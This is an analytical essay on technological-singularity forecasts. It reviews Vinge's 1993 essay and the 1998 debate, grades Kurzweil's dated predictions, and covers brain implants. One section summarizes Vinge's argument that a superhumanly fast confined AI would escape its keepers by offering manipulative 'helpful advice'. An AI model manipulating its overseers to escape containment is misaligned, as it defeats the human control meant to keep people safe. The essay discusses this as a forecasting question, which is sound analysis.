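Von Foerster and colleagues got their date by extending a population curve. Vernor Vinge expected the human era to end because of a particular event, the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium in March 1993, he forecast that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

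Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users could reasonably be called superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware. In 2003 comments printed with the essay in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), Vinge added that the fourth also depends on it indirectly.

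The forecast rests mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades. Charles Platt, a friendly critic, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This is a better forecast than his thirty-year one, which expired in March 2023 and covers only the "means" to create superhuman intelligence. Nobody can show that the means were missing in 2023, since someone might have had them without knowing how to use them.

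The dates also depend on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants accepted an estimate that hardware would catch up in 10 to 40 years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people assume, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a factor of a thousand takes 15 years and a factor of ten billion takes 50, which puts the two minorities' dates around 2007 and 2042.

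### Why speed is not enough

Vinge called superhuman minds "the essence of the Singularity". Without them, he expected only an excess of new technology that nobody would properly absorb. He reasoned that better minds change how invention works. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected superhuman minds to run such simulations faster still and use them to design their own successors, the runaway process that Good had described in 1965.

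In 1998 Vinge applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build things almost atom by atom. He thought that if people had such machines but were no more intelligent, their design problems would become so complex that progress would level off.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-level mind that runs faster, while a strongly superhuman one is better in some deeper way that is hard for us to describe. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't, and similarly a very fast human might never have the insights of a strongly superhuman mind. The speed explosion that Chalmers described, in which machines get faster without getting more intelligent, would produce only the weak kind.

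But dogs may be a poor guide to people. A dog can't write anything down, so it makes little use of what earlier dogs learned. People went from the first farming villages to spacecraft in about ten thousand years, with little change in their brains. At a million times normal speed, a human mind would live through that much time in less than four days. "Weak" seems a strange word for such a mind, even though it would have few colleagues and would still have to wait for experiments at normal speed.

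### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Eric Drexler, who made nanotechnology famous, hoped that people could confine a superhuman machine and safely use its results. Vinge thought this impractical and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to an escape. The other option was to build rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable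 than a machine without them, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version.

These arguments are hard to reconcile with Vinge's claim in the same essay that a superhuman machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. If so, whoever builds it gains no advantage over a rival, and a government that understood this would have a good reason to stop. The argument from competition works better for the earlier steps, because ordinary advances in automation do give their builders an advantage. Vinge also expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who made it, so competitors might keep going past the point where they would have wanted to stop.

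### Intelligence amplification

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for people reaching superhuman intelligence by improving themselves with computers and networks. Most people imagine a separate machine instead, but Vinge thought amplification was probably easier because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. It was also already under way, often without its developers noticing. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

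Some of Vinge's suggested projects were modest. He wanted programs that let people steer a computer's search for a solution by intuition, chess tournaments open to human-computer teams, and office networks that would make a group more effective than its members. He also wanted people to be able to reach a network without sitting at a desk, which anyone with a phone can now do. He made less comfortable proposals too, such as giving the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures, which might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

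The concept of amplified intelligence has no clear threshold. Vinge counted every improvement in finding and sharing information as a gain over natural intelligence. By that standard, a public library amplifies intelligence too. A team that gets top marks on every test already beats any unaided person at tests, yet Vinge obviously didn't think the singularity had happened by 1993.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building a mind from nothing. By the end of the essay he was sure only that it might provide more options. One of his reviewers noted that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". People also carry millions of years of evolved aggression, so a mind built from nothing might be more benign than an enhanced human. In 2005 Vinge described a friend with the same worry, who said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods,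 he would trust only himself to go first.

Vinge called the danger real. To reduce it, he suggested that governments encourage public research, since nobody can ban secret military research, and that as many people as possible share the benefits. He still saw an advantage in amplification, because it might let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached. Vinge (2010) thought the runaway could be gradual, but that an abrupt one would not be especially safe, since humans are "naturally bloody-minded".

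The comparison with a mind built from nothing is weaker than it used to be. Today's language models have no evolved instincts, but they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of which describes people deceiving and killing each other.

### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. In September 1998, they and anyone else who was interested argued about it for two weeks on the Extropians email list.

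Vinge was used to people doubting that a machine could ever match a human mind, but this group mostly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In a 1995 Wired interview, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he had said that things are "completely unknowable" past the singularity. He also liked to compare humans trying to understand their successors to goldfish trying to understand humans.

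Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. Since people can think abstractly, they should be able to grasp the general nature of a much better mind, even if slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the thirteen, noted that if nobody can foresee any effect of present actions on the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well.

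Finney (1998) accepted the comparison of people to insects but drew a different conclusion. A butterfly has no idea what a human is thinking, but it does quite well by treating humans as large animals to avoid. Cockroaches and lice have benefited even more from humans. People might likewise predict the few things about superhumans that matter to them. This is a good answer to the claim that superhumans would be completely unknowable, but it isn't very reassuring, because superhumans could still do harm that people can't foresee, just as butterflies can't foresee insecticide.

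Vinge admitted that he had no decisive counterargument, only an intuition. He had also come to think it more plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a person but would have extraordinarily good intuition. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible within a few more years of technical progress, and that it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable" than before. This position is easier to defend but much harder to test, since new technology often baffles people at first. Hanson gave up and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

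The other dispute was about timing. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson wrote that most people would accept enormous changes over a billion years, but that Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman AI and offered no supporting analysis. Vinge's main argument was an analogy with the rise of humans. Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years even though brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster in the last century without much effect on the rate of progress. Engineers had better tools each decade, but their design problems also got harder.

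Finney suggested that computers were still too small a part of the world's total thinking power. Hanson answered that even if they came to dominate it, the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough to count as Vinge's singularity. Nordhaus, who set the threshold at 20% growth a year, would have counted it, since doubling every two years means growth of about 41% a year. Hanson's objection about faster computers has held up for another quarter of a century, because AI's measured effect on productivity is still small. Finney could still be right, though, because the machines may only now be getting good enough to matter.

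### Hours or decades

Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one. In his 2003 comments in *The Transhumanist Reader*, he described a "hard takeoff" as a transition to superhuman control within a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff" as one that takes decades or perhaps more than a century. Two years later he shortened the hard takeoff to perhaps less than 100 hours and the soft takeoff to years, which still left a transition of six months outside both descriptions.

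Vinge thought people could plan for a soft takeoff and experiment along the way, while a hard one would be more like an earthquake. The worst case he could imagine was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two countries, both convinced that whoever got there first would win for good. Decades' worth of spying might then fit into the last few hours, when each side would take enormous risks.

The case for a hard takeoff is thin. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a 2008 essay in which Vinge imagined researchers trying variations of a theory until one experiment worked and transformed the world within hours. He based this partly on Slammer, a computer worm that spread across the internet in minutes in 2003. But a worm only copies itself, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly a program could become more intelligent. He also argued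 that early humans changed things far faster than other animals did, which is true, but those changes still took many thousands of years.

Vinge told a conference of AI researchers in 2010 that he was keeping his forecast window of 2005 to 2030, but he now thought the best analogy was the Cambrian explosion, which CEIBS and Tezign later applied to business. He expected several routes to succeed at once and produce a great variety of minds within decades, unless the first arrivals blocked the rest. He also thought the new minds should be glad to have ordinary humans around as an "all-purpose backup" in case a disaster destroyed the machines.

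### If no singularity comes

During the 1998 discussion, Vinge listed the possible outcomes in order of likelihood. He ranked a very hard takeoff from huge numbers of small networked computers first, and no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software, second. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle merging of humanity and its machines. Ordinary AI research wasn't among the four, although it has made the most visible progress since.

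In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) worked out the second possibility, starting from the failed software projects and weak demand for hardware that he had already named as symptoms. In his scenario, chip manufacturers slow down even if physics would allow further improvement, and research that needs better computers then stagnates. By 2040, elderly nerds in retirement homes ask where the singularity is. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge expected programmers in such a world to choose between "software archeology" and reinventing the wheel.

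Vinge considered several possible long-term futures. One was nuclear war, which he thought people had stopped taking seriously enough. Another was a golden age with a smaller population and a high standard of living for everyone. He found a third future more plausible than the golden age, in which civilization repeatedly collapses in disasters and recovers. He said people know almost nothing about such cycles because they have only one history to learn from. As a remedy, he proposed settling space, where many separate societies could survive each other's mistakes and learn from one another. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome that wasn't a catastrophe.

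### The signs in December 2026

Vinge listed signs that would show which way things were going. The table scores the main ones.

| Sign | First listed | Points to | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over higher-level work | 1993 | Singularity | Partly seen |
| Lasting technological unemployment | 1993 | Singularity | Not seen |
| Ideas spread ever faster | 1993 | Singularity | Too vague |
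| Biological methods replace ordinary software engineering | 1998 | Singularity | Seen in AI |
| Top research groups don't run short of skilled people | 1998 | Singularity | Too vague |
| Hardware curves level off | 1993 | No singularity | Not seen, but slower |
| Nothing "wakes up" | 1993 | No singularity | Too vague |
| Demand for hardware falls behind | 2005 | No singularity | Not seen |
| Large software projects fail | 1998 | No singularity | Too vague |

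AI now does some of the work of programmers and customer-support staff, but neither the Danish records nor the American Census data show any sign of mass unemployment. Vinge also expected truly productive work to be done by an ever smaller elite. The customer-support study suggests otherwise, since the AI assistant helped the weakest agents most.

As evidence that ideas were spreading faster, Vinge said that his own used to take decades to become familiar and now took about eighteen months. He conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

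The best of the signs came from the 1998 replies, where Vinge wrote that he would bet on failure if programmers kept specifying exactly what large systems should do. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was more likely, and within ten or fifteen years (by 2008 or 2013) the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Neural networks, which loosely imitate brain cells and learn from examples, took over image recognition from 2012. Language models are also neural networks, and they usually choose their words partly at random. Vinge was right about the method, but it removes only one obstacle, and a system that learns won't necessarily become superhuman.

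The speed of individual processors stalled in about the early 2000s, mainly because of heat, but hardware kept improving because manufacturers used more processors at once. The world's top-ranked supercomputer passed a trillion calculations per second in 1997, a thousand times that in 2008 and a million times that in 2022. The first thousandfold gain took 11 years and the second took 14. Demand is keeping up, since American spending on data centers exceeds its earlier trend by more than 1% of GDP.

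Failing software projects are a poor sign because, as Vinge said, some will fail whether or not the singularity happens. "Waking up" is a worse sign, because he gave no test for it and a machine might outthink people without being awake. His 2007 talk gives a clearer standard, creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". No machine meets it yet, since people still do some intellectual work better than any AI. Vinge died in March 2024, and his forecast window has four years left.

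## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and his dated predictions

Vinge extended the trend in computer hardware as far as the first superhuman mind and thought nobody could predict what would come after it. Ray Kurzweil thinks much the same trend lets him date later events too. Kurzweil is an inventor who worked on early machines for reading text and recognizing speech, and is now a researcher at Google. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029, brains to connect to the internet in the 2030s, and people to merge with AI by 2045, a merger he calls the Singularity.

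### The law

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that an evolving system uses the results of one stage to build the next, so each stage takes less time than the one before. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, but evolution sped up once DNA gave life a way to record what worked. Technology continues the process, because engineers use today's computers to design better ones. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on it, which speeds up progress further.

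Progress with any single method follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then flattening as the method reaches its limits. Kurzweil expects a new method to then take over and start another S-curve, so that overall progress remains exponential. He counts five methods in computing, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019 and thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would come next.

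In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to "all of technology". By the time of *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he had limited it to information technologies, such as computing and genome sequencing. When some critics asked why razors had gone from one blade to two to four but not to eight, he replied that razors are not an information technology. The narrower law is easier to believe, but it gives less support to his forecasts about the body, since a robot in the bloodstream has to do more than process information.

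### 20,000 years of progress in a century

Kurzweil claimed that the 21st century would produce about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. The figure seems to come from counting the first decade as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, the third as 80 and so on, up to 10,240 for the tenth, for a total of 20,460. This method applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years.

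A bigger problem is that Kurzweil measures progress in "paradigm shifts", such as the arrival of the World Wide Web, and there is no agreed way to count them. Productivity is the closest thing to an official measure of progress, and its growth in the United States shows no sign of doubling every decade.

### The double exponential

The law is easier to test on the amount of computing a dollar buys. In ordinary exponential growth, this amount would double at regular intervals. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from the 20th century and found that the intervals were getting shorter. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

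His explanation is a short model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computing power per dollar is proportional to W. Better computers help people learn how to build better ones, so W grows in proportion to itself, or dW/dt = aW. That is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = aNW, and the percentage growth rate, aN, now rises exponentially too. W still never becomes infinite on any date, unlike the population in the 1960 equation. (Kurzweil makes a mistake in solving the equation. His answer has t² in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise only in a straight line. But his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.)

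The formula he fitted to the data is

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

For 2005, 3.4^1.05 is 3.615. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives an exponent of 10.69, so $1,000 should have bought about 10^10.69, or 49 billion, calculations per second. For 2023, the exponent is 16.03, which gives about 11 million billion calculations per second, an increase of about 221,000 times in 18 years.

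In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil puts the real increase at about 11,200 times, a twentieth of what the formula gives. He now puts the doubling time at about 16 months, but under the formula it should have fallen from between 14 and 15 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. His new chart of computing per dollar is "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth, whereas in 2001 he stressed that the line was not straight. His own figures therefore no longer support the second exponential, although computing has kept getting cheaper at a remarkable rate.

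The slower growth has delayed one of his milestones. Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (100 billion neurons, with 1,000 connections each, at 200 calculations per second per connection), and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. Data in the 2024 book allow a rough check. A PDP-1 computer did about 100,000 operations per second in 1959 and cost about $120,000, or $1.25 million in 2023 money, so a dollar bought 0.08 operations per second. A dollar in 2023 bought about 1.6 trillion times as much, or 128 billion operations per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 1.3 × 10^14, roughly 150 times too little to match his estimate for a brain. At one doubling every 16 months, $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing in about 2033, ten years later than he expected.

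Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) found a larger gap, a factor of about 1,000, by comparing an earlier version of the forecast with an Apple iMac Pro, though that computer provides relatively few calculations for its price.

### From cheap computers to merged minds

Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He predicted that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. He has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and the money will go to the winner's chosen charity. His 2005 book dated the Singularity to 2045, and *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes intelligent nanorobots throughout people's bodies and brains. His 2024 book keeps both dates and predicts that brains will connect to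 the cloud in the 2030s.

Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity has changed more than his predicted dates. In 2001 he defined it as a period of extremely rapid technological change. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he defines it as the merger of people and machines, in which people add "virtual neurons in the cloud" to their brains and gain millions of times their natural computing power. He expects exponential growth that eventually becomes very fast, rather than the sudden takeoff that Vinge feared.

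Kurzweil's growth curves support only some of the steps in his route to the merger. The best supported is cheap computing, and its timing depends little on his estimate of how many calculations the brain does. If a brain does ten times as many as he thinks, computers would need only 3.3 more doublings, or about four and a half years at the present rate.

Kurzweil accepted that enough hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He thought the most promising way to get the software it would also need was to scan the brain in detail and copy how each region works. He also expected computers to learn by reading documents, and to understand what they read by the 2010s. Learning by reading is much closer than brain scanning to how today's language models came about, though his date was a little early.

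Kurzweil's prediction also depends on nanobots being built. He wrote in 2001 that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a device one millimeter wide in 2001 would be about seven micrometers wide by 2030, roughly the size of a red blood cell. But a working nanobot would also need power, a way to communicate through living tissue and a way to stay in the brain without causing a stroke. Kurzweil treated size and cost as the main obstacles, and he has no trend for the other requirements.

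The nanobots would also have to send signals that the brain can use. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), Kurzweil described the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of our thinking, as about 300 million "pattern recognizers", and proposed adding more of them in the cloud. Trends in computer prices cannot show whether this would work. It might if the neocortex consists of similar units and can accept more of them, but the extra units could be useless, however cheap, if thinking depends on details that differ from one region or person to the next.

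Kurzweil's last step is to assume that the merged mind is still a person. By the time of the link, he expects the artificial part of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. He concludes that AI will extend people rather than compete with them. But if the artificial part could do nearly everything just as well alone, it might be more accurate to call the merged mind an AI with a human component.

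Kurzweil saw part of this difficulty in his 2001 essay, where he asks what would happen if someone copied his brain into a computer while he slept. The copy would claim to be Ray, but the original would still be there and would not agree to die. He then imagines surgeons replacing his neurons a few at a time. He would feel like the same man after each operation, yet the result would be the same as copying him and destroying the original. He leaves the puzzle unresolved, although the merger depends on people trusting the gradual version.

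### The scorecards

The 1999 book describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, which makes it the best source of forecasts to check. Kurzweil graded his own 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, and Luu notes that Peter Diamandis and others have repeated this figure.

"Essentially correct" means that Kurzweil expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He defends this category with the example of the Turing test. If a computer passes in 2033, he will lose the bet, but he will still have been closer than critics who expected it to take centuries. That is a fair reply to those critics, but a generous way to grade a forecast with a date.

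Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to do the grading instead. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine people graded on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group graded them through a volunteering site called Youtopia. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 people submitted 3,078 grades.

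| Predictions for | Graders | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's volunteers | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

The remaining grades were "partially correct" in Kurzweil's case and "cannot decide" in the others. For 2019, about half of all grades were plainly "false".

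The volunteers were mostly readers of a website about rationality and AI, so they are not a random sample, but they had less reason than Kurzweil to grade generously. None of these percentages measures his skill very well. In his instructions, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told graders to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. The prediction for 2019 with the best average grade was that society would still have an underclass. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, but when a reader asked him what the chance rate was, he admitted that this was only an impression.

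### How two fair graders could disagree

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, such as rings and earrings, and he marks the prediction correct. His evidence includes music players clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. A grader who takes "embedded" loosely could agree, since people did carry small computers everywhere, but a stricter one would object that putting a phone in a jacket pocket doesn't embed it in the jacket.

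Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He grades this "essentially correct" by imagining someone at a desk and counting the phone, camera, headset and printer. He also counts each processing core as a computer, noting that chips were starting to have several. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* replied that a chip with several cores is still one computer. If four devices had three cores each, Kurzweil would count 12 computers and the reader would count 4, even if they agreed on every fact about the devices.

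Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly use phones that translate speech. He writes that nobody could buy one as of June 2009, but that such apps were among the most popular for smartphones by December. Someone judging only whether the technology arrived on time could count the prediction as true. But most people in 2009 didn't own a smartphone, so "commonly" overstated its use.

Vague wording makes such defenses easier. One example in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* is the forecast that computers would disappear by about 2010. If "disappear" means being built into ordinary objects, computers had been disappearing for decades. But Kurzweil (2002) had been more specific in *The future of accelerating intelligence*, where he expected glasses and contact lenses to project images onto the retina by 2009, and websites to become virtual places where people would meet.

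Kurzweil's accuracy score also depends on how his statements are divided into predictions. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Only the second half was true, so the statement scores 50% if counted as two predictions, but as a single prediction it was wrong about the part anyone would have found interesting.

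### Programs did better than bodies

Kurzweil's errors have a pattern. The 2019 graders all agreed on five predictions, which they judged false. All five concerned virtual reality or touch at a distance, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through the eyes. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, where he foresaw the wide use of neural networks and captions that appear as someone speaks. Some of these software predictions had come true only shortly before 2019, and a person extending the trends of 1999 might not have expected them.

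Kurzweil's success at predicting software is odd, because his law measures hardware. It gives the price of a calculation but not the date when someone will write a program that understands speech. His success therefore owes something to his judgment as an engineer who worked on speech recognition, and less to the law.

His dates for AI have also been steadier than his dates for bodies and brains.

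| Forecast | Earlier date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the Turing test | 2029 (in 1999) | 2029, probably sooner (in 2024) |
| The Singularity | 2045 (in 2005) | 2045 (in 2024) |
| Nanobots link brains to computers | 2029 (in 2002) | 2030s (in 2024) |
| Life expectancy rises by over a year per year | 2012 (in 2002) | 2032 (in 2026) |

The prediction in the last row is the clearest failure. American life expectancy was about 77 in 2002 and 79 in 2024, a gain of two years in 22. Gefen (2026), in *By 2032, we will defeat aging*, reports that scientists find the new date intriguing but are far from convinced. The new forecast uses a slightly different measure, years of healthy life, but has the same threshold of one year gained per calendar year.

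The economist John Quiggin reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's work as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), and joked in the subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. The joke fits Kurzweil's forecasts about aging better than his forecast about AI, which he set for 2029 in 1999 and hasn't moved with three years left. Kurzweil notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and later to as early as 2026. On Science Friday he said of the Turing test that "it probably will happen sooner". Wider agreement doesn't make the forecast true, but it was much less popular in 1999.

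### S-curves and milestones

Doc.surf's *Technological singularity* lists the physicist Theodore Modis and Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, among the critics of the singularity. Modis objects that growth in nature follows S-curves, which look exponential in their early part. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles forever, while another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five doublings the first is 32 and the second is 31, a difference that few measurements are precise enough to detect. After ten doublings the first is 1,024 and the second is only about 506.

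Kurzweil replies that he already accepts that each method reaches its limits, and that a new method keeps the overall growth going. This has happened in computing so far, though not as he expected. Memory chips now come in stacked layers, but nanotubes have not replaced silicon, and much of the recent gain came from specialized chips that do many simple calculations at once. But nothing guarantees that a new method will be found. Passenger jets fly no faster today than in the 1960s, even though airlines would have paid well for a cheap, quiet way to fly faster.

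Modis also objects to the milestones. Kurzweil's books include charts in which the gaps between great events, from the first cells to the computer, get shorter toward the present. Modis had compiled the list behind one of these charts and found that an S-curve, which implies that change will slow in the coming decades, fitted it about as well as an exponential. Any such list depends on what its compiler remembers. Someone who names three important events from the last ten years, three from the last hundred and three from the last thousand will see acceleration whether or not there was any. According to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner counted differently and concluded that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916. The article calls Huebner and Kurzweil equally "kooky".

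AI progress in 2025 and 2026 makes it harder to believe that technological change had peaked by 2000. But most of this objection still holds, because progress is also fast in the middle of an S-curve.

### When ideas get harder to find

In Kurzweil's model, knowledge grows by the same percentage every year if spending on computing stays constant. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) tested a similar assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They compared the growth of chip density with the research effort behind it, and found that keeping up Moore's law, with density doubling about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that growth required increasing research effort in farming, medicine and the wider economy.

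These figures allow a rough estimate of φ in Sandberg's growth equation, X′ = gX^φ, if g is multiplied by the number of researchers. Chip density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%. For growth to stay steady, the extra researchers must offset the increasing difficulty, so 7 = (1 − φ) × 35, and φ is about 0.8, compared with 1 in Kurzweil's model. This apparently small difference may explain why more money and more people have sustained steady exponential growth in computing without producing his double exponential.

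Kurzweil can answer that growing resources were part of the law from the start. He could now add that AI will supply the researchers. If their number rises in proportion to computing power, the exponent becomes 1.8, which is high enough for explosive growth. AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, so this answer is much stronger than it was in 2020. But new chip factories are still slow to build and test.

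### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known objection in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks it into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of these was likely to work by 2045. Understanding the brain would require science to speed up enormously, but he expected it to slow down. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his reason, that the structure of the brain "is getting harder as we learn more". Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

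Kurzweil had answered a similar worry ten years earlier. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, but the human genome holds only about a billion bytes, or perhaps 100 million without the repetition. That is far too little to specify each connection, so the genome must contain a fairly compact plan that the brain uses over and over. This is a good argument that the brain is simpler than a full list of its parts, but a short plan can still produce something very hard to understand. Kurzweil estimates that experience then makes the brain more than ten million times as complex as the plan.

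The brake has mattered much less for AI than Allen expected. Developers took the third way and trained neural networks on human writing, without first finding out how the brain produces it. The resulting models can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It is still debatable whether they will match humans at everything by 2029, but limited knowledge of the brain no longer looks like the reason they would fail.

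Merging people with machines requires work on the brain itself. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that by the 2020s it would be possible to map all the neurons and connections in a human brain that matter to behavior. In 2024 scientists published a map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. AI helped to trace the fly's neurons and will probably make larger maps possible. But a map of connections doesn't show which signal would give a person a new thought. To find that out, researchers have to test devices in living people and wait to see whether the devices are safe.

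## Brain implants and how much information they carry

More than 30 people have received a brain implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016. Some of them can move a cursor by thought about as fast as other people move one with a mouse. Musk hopes that such devices will eventually let people merge with AI. So far the implants have gone to people with paralysis or severe speech problems, and no implant has made a healthy person more intelligent.

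### From nerve cells to words

Nerve cells, or neurons, send each other short electrical pulses. The most precise implants have electrodes thin enough to sit beside individual neurons and pick up their pulses. The electrodes usually go into the motor cortex, which controls movement and often keeps working after an injury or disease has cut it off from the muscles. A person with paralyzed hands can still produce the signals for moving a finger by trying to move it.

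A program called a decoder then learns which signals go with which movements. Researchers record the pulses while the person tries to move a cursor right, then left. Suppose neuron A fires 20 times a second for "right" and 5 times for "left", while neuron B does the opposite. If A later fires 17 times a second and B fires 6 times, the person probably wants to move the cursor right. Real neurons are much noisier than this, so the decoder combines signals from many of them. It updates the cursor many times a second.

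Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a similar system that predicted letters from two people's attempts to type with their paralyzed fingers. A language model then corrected the text. One of the two reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong. According to Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*, setting up the system took as few as 30 practice sentences.

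Speech implants decode attempted movements of the lips, tongue and jaw. The decoder estimates which sound the person is trying to make, and a language model finds the most likely words. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded 62 words a minute from a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. About a quarter of the words were wrong when she used a large vocabulary. A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues at UC Davis got the error rate below 3% with a man who also had ALS.

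That man's later use of his implant is probably more important. Particle News' *Brain implant lets man with ALS speak and use a computer* (2026) summarizes a study, evidently of the same man, who has 256 electrodes and used them at home nearly every day for almost two years without researchers present. He produced nearly 2 million words at an average of 56 a minute. At that rate, speaking took about 600 hours. He used the system for about 3,800 hours in total, partly to control a cursor.

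### Sending signals into the brain

Sending signals into the brain is harder than reading them out. A decoder can use any pattern that reliably accompanies a movement, even if nobody knows why it does, but stimulation has to create a pattern the brain can interpret. Each pulse of current activates many neighboring neurons at once, including some that would not normally fire together. When the pulse is delivered to the brain's visual areas, the person usually sees a small flash of light, and a hundred of these flashes form only a crude image.

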